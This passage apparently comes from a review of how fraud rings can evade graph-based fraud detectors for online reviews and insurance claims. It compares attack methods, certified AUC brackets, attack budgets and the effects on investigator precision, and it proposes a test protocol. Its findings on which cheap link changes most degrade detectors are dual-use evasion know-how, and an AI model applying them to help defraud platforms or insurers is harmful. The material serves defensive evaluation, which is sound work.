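Actual errors were smaller. When the team kept only 5% of the validation labels, a median of 26 frauds, their selection procedure, CARS-D, chose a detector worse than the graph-free one in 9% of draws, by up to 0.099. With all the labels, it did so in 3% of runs, by at most 0.014. But the formula assumes that the nodes are independent, and members of a ring are not, so a hundred claims from five rings provide much less evidence than a hundred claims from fifty rings.

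### Why a failed attack proves little

A detector that survives an attack may still be vulnerable, because the search may have missed an attack that works. Suppose a ring can link a fraudulent review to any one of 1,000 honest reviews, and any one of five of those links would push the fraudulent review's score below the cutoff. An attack program that tries 50 links at random will miss all five about 77% of the time, and the detector will look robust.

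For a linear detector, Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim could calculate the exact worst case and compare it with what ordinary attack programs found. The table shows the AUC on their synthetic graph. Without an attack, the AUC was 0.893.

| Attack on the linear detector | Budget 1 | Budget 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Changes designed on another detector | 0.753 | 0.608 |
| Search over simple ways to spend the budget | 0.727 | 0.610 |
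| Gradient attack | 0.659 | 0.415 |
| Exact worst case | 0.518 | 0.170 |
| Graph-free detector, for comparison | 0.702 | 0.702 |

The worst attack makes the detector perform much worse than the version without the graph. A tester who ran only the first two attacks with a budget of 1 would wrongly conclude that the links still helped.

GNNs and tree ensembles are too complex for this exact method. For them, the team wrote a program that scores every candidate change to a target's links, makes the most damaging one and repeats until the budget runs out. This attack lowered the worst-case AUC of normally trained detectors further, by a median of 0.108 and a maximum of 0.299. Adversarially trained trees had been the strongest existing defence against the earlier attacks, but against the new one they did worse than graph-free trees on three of the five graphs.

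Even this search can miss two changes that work only in combination, because it picks the best single change at each step. When the team tried every combination within a small pool of candidate changes, they found a lower score for half of the sampled targets on average.

### How to read a bracket

A certificate can supply the other half of the answer. An attack shows that the worst case is at least this bad, and a proof shows that it can be no worse than some lower limit. Together they form a bracket around the true worst-case AUC:

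$$\frac{1}{n_+ n_-} \sum_{v,w} \mathbb{I}(\ell_v > s_w) \;\le\; A_{\text{true}} \;\le\; A_{\text{attack}}$$

Here $\ell_v$ is a proven lower bound on the score of fraudulent node *v* under any attack within the budget, $s_w$ is the score of honest node *w*, and the sum counts the pairs that the detector is guaranteed to still rank correctly.

Suppose four honest reviews score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and two fraudulent ones score 0.7 and 0.8. Every fraudulent review outscores every honest one, so the AUC is 1. The best attack found lowers the fraudulent scores to 0.45 and 0.55, which leaves five of the eight pairs in the right order and an AUC of 0.625. A proof shows that no attack can push the scores below 0.3 and 0.45, so at least three pairs stay in order and the AUC can't fall below 0.375. The true worst case therefore lies between 0.375 and 0.625. If a detector that ignores the graph has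 an AUC of 0.7, using the links makes detection worse under attack, whereas if its AUC is 0.3, using them helps. If its AUC is 0.5, these bounds are too wide to tell which detector is better.

Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim calculated 20 brackets for normally trained GNNs and trees, and 17 were loose (wider than 0.05). Even a loose bracket can settle a comparison, as these examples show. "Cheap" and "verified" describe how easily a ring can change links such as a shared user or card.

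| Graph, scenario and budget | Detector | Bracket | Graph-free AUC | Effect of links under attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| YelpChi, cheap, 2 | Trees with averages | 0.070–0.442 | 0.935 | Harmful |
| Amazon, cheap, 2 | Trees with averages | 0.914–0.971 | 0.977 | Harmful |
| Tolokers, cheap, 2 | R-GCN chosen by CARS-D | 0.727–0.741 | 0.740 | Undecided |
| S-FFSD, verified, 20 | R-GCN chosen by CARS-D | 0.811–0.858 | 0.788 | Helpful |
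| YelpChi, verified, 20 | Trees chosen by CARS-D | 0.952–0.952 | 0.935 | Helpful |

For detectors chosen by CARS-D, 15 of 20 brackets were no wider than 0.01. Many of those detectors ignore the graph, so an attack on links can't affect them and a narrow bracket is to be expected.

The proofs assume that each fraudulent node changes only its own links and that honest nodes' scores stay fixed. The second assumption had little effect on the results. When the team applied the changes for all targets at once, the AUC differed from the separate calculation by 0.001 on average and 0.051 at most. However, the brackets do not cover new accounts, reviews or claims, which are the most obvious things for a ring to add.

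### Budgets in accounts, reviews and claims

The number of attack nodes per target shows what a ring must do more clearly than a budget of "5% of nodes" does. By that measure, Choi and colleagues allowed about 5.2 new reviews per target on YelpChi, 4.5 new articles per target on the news graph and 3.4 new claims per target on LifeIns.

A tester should also translate links into the actions a ring would take to create them. For reviews, this means counting the accounts opened or bought, the reviews posted and the months spent. For insurance, it means counting the policies, claims and cooperating doctors or garages. The platform's own software should then build the links from those actions, as in the YelpChi test where Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim changed a review's account, rating or date.

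Results at a single attack budget can mislead, so a curve showing performance across budgets is more informative. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim tried budgets from 1 to 50 in the cheap scenario, with a single run on each graph. The normally trained graph detectors fell below their graph-free counterparts after one or two changes per node, except for the trees on Amazon, which fell behind only at a budget of 5. Averaged over five runs, however, those trees were already slightly behind at a budget of 2.

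Prices are harder to choose because nobody has measured them for insurance or reviews. A tester can instead calculate the price at which a relation becomes safe to use. A linear detector that uses only YelpChi's same-user links would withstand a budget of 20 only if the cheap-account prices rose tenfold. For Tolokers, they would have to rise twentyfold. A platform may find it easier to judge whether identity checks make an account ten times harder to obtain than to put an exact price on one.

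### When investigators can open only 300 cases

AUC measures how well a detector ranks all claims, but investigators check only the highest-ranked ones. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and can investigate 300. Its detector has an AUC of 0.95, and 240 of the 300 claims it ranks highest are fraudulent, a precision of 80%.

A ring then disguises those 240 claims so that each ranks behind 5% of the honest ones. They make up 24% of the fraud, so the AUC falls by only 0.24 × 0.05 = 0.012, to 0.938. But 4,950 honest claims now rank ahead of them, so investigators review none of the 240. They review the next 240 claims in the ranking instead. If 24 of those are fraudulent, precision falls from 80% to 8%.

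The same effect is smaller in Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim's results on YelpChi. The table gives the share of fraud that each detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of honest reviews, under an attack with cheap accounts and a budget of 2. The precision figures are calculated from those rates for two shares of fraud: 14.5%, as in YelpChi, and 1%, similar to LifeIns.

| Detector under attack | AUC | Fraud caught | Precision, 14.5% fraud | Precision, 1% fraud |
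|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Graph-free trees | 0.935 | 45.8% | 89% | 32% |
| Adversarially trained trees with averages | 0.919 | 34.6% | 85% | 26% |
| Graph-free network | 0.836 | 17.8% | 75% | 15% |
| Trees with averages | 0.442 | 0.3% | 5% | 0.3% |

The first two rows differ by only 0.016 in AUC, but the adversarially trained trees catch about a quarter less fraud. AUC can even rank detectors in the wrong order. On S-FFSD, a dataset of simulated card payments, adversarially trained trees had a lower AUC under attack than the graph-free network (0.702 against 0.788) but caught more fraud at a 1% false-alarm rate (35.6% against 31.4%).

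A detector's performance can also fall over time without any attack. In *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026), a random forest's AUC fell from 0.977 on validation data to 0.853 in a later period. Its average precision, which summarises precision across the ranking, fell from 0.925 to 0.537. Part of the drop in average precision reflects the lower share of fraud in the later period, which makes high precision harder to achieve, but investigators would notice the drop whatever its cause.

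### False alarms

The misclassification rate on a ring means little without the number of honest people flagged, because a detector that flagged every claim would have a rate of zero. On YelpChi before the attack, PC-GNN missed 59% of the ring reviews and misclassified 17% of the other test reviews, while CARE-GNN missed 30% and misclassified 23%. CARE-GNN may flag more reviews of every kind, which would explain part of its apparent advantage under attack. Comparing the two at the same false-alarm rate would show whether this explains any of the advantage.

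Choi and colleagues found that MonTi hardly changed the error rate among bystander nodes, but that rate combines missed frauds with false alarms, so a rise in one could cancel a fall in the other.

For an honest claimant, a false alarm can mean a delayed payment and intrusive questions. An honest reviewer may lose a review or an account, and the restaurant loses a genuine rating. If *p* is the probability that a flagged claim is fraudulent, investigating it is worthwhile when

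$$pS > c + (1-p)h$$

where *S* is the payout saved, *c* is the cost of the investigation and *h* is the harm to an honest claimant. With illustrative values of £10,000, £500 and £1,000, *p* must exceed 1,500 / 11,000, or about 14%. In the example with 300 investigations, the average case was well above that limit before the attack and below it afterwards.

The value of *h* is largely guesswork. Liang and colleagues reported precision and money saved, but not what happened to the honest customers among the flagged accounts. They also found that shopping history provided the most useful features, since people who had spent a lot in the past year were rarely fraudsters. New customers and people who buy little have no such record and may be falsely flagged more often, so a tester should report their false-alarm rate separately.

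### A test protocol

The following protocol is a synthesis. Most of its parts come from published studies, but no single study uses them all.

1. Compare the detector with a graph-free version of the same learner, as Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim did. Remove any feature that summarises a node's neighbours, and let the attacker change the remaining features of both detectors.
2. Train on earlier data and test on later data, with every known member of a ring on the same side of the dividing date. Leave out rings that straddle it, and use only labels that existed when each claim or review arrived. This step follows from the work on leakage, though holding out whole rings is an addition.
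3. Attack all of a ring's targets with one altered graph, as Choi and colleagues did. Also record how many attack nodes the detector flags, which they did not report.
4. Design the attack for the detector under test, as Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend. Use several attack programs, including a thorough search, and give a proven lower limit where one exists.
5. Repeat the attack over a range of budgets and prices, following Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim, with each budget stated as actions per target.
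6. Report results by ring size, as Choi and colleagues did on the news graph, but give every ring the same number of attack nodes per target, which is another addition.
7. Fix the number of investigations and report the money lost. Nash-Detect's estimate of restaurant revenue is the model for this step, and its extension to insurance is a synthesis.

The average in step 6 also depends on how rings are weighted. Choi and colleagues weight each ring by its number of targets. If an attack hides 90% of one ring of 50 and 10% of each of ten rings of five, the weighted average is 50%, while the unweighted average is only 17%. An insurer worried about total losses may prefer the first figure, but the second better describes a typical ring.

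For step 7, an insurer can add up its losses as

$$\text{Loss} = \sum_{t \in M} P_t + \sum_{a \in A} P_a + cI + hF$$

where *M* contains the fraudulent claims that the detector missed, *A* contains the attack claims that the insurer paid, and $P_t$ and $P_a$ are the payouts. *I* is the number of investigations and *F* is the number of honest claimants flagged. In the example with 300 investigations, the attack hides 216 more fraudulent claims overall and flags 216 more honest ones. With the same illustrative values, the loss rises by £2.16 million in payouts and £216,000 in harm to honest claimants, plus whatever the insurer pays on attack claims. The AUC fell by 0.012.

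The table shows how far three of the most relevant studies meet the protocol.

| Requirement | Choi and colleagues | Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim | Nash-Detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-free baseline | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whole rings held out | No | No | Partly: new accounts, same restaurants |
| Several targets at once | Yes | Yes, with all test frauds as one ring | Yes |
| Adaptive attack | Partly: surrogate of the same design | Yes | Partly: five fixed strategies |
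| Range of costs | No, only of budgets | Yes | No |
| Results by ring size | Yes, on one graph | No | No |
| Money lost | No | No | Yes, estimated revenue |

Other studies meet individual requirements. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues tested on insurance claims from a later year, though without an attack, and Frankart and colleagues measured the cost of their attacks in real transactions. An insurer is well placed to fill the largest gap, because its investigation files record which claims belonged to the same ring and when each one was discovered.
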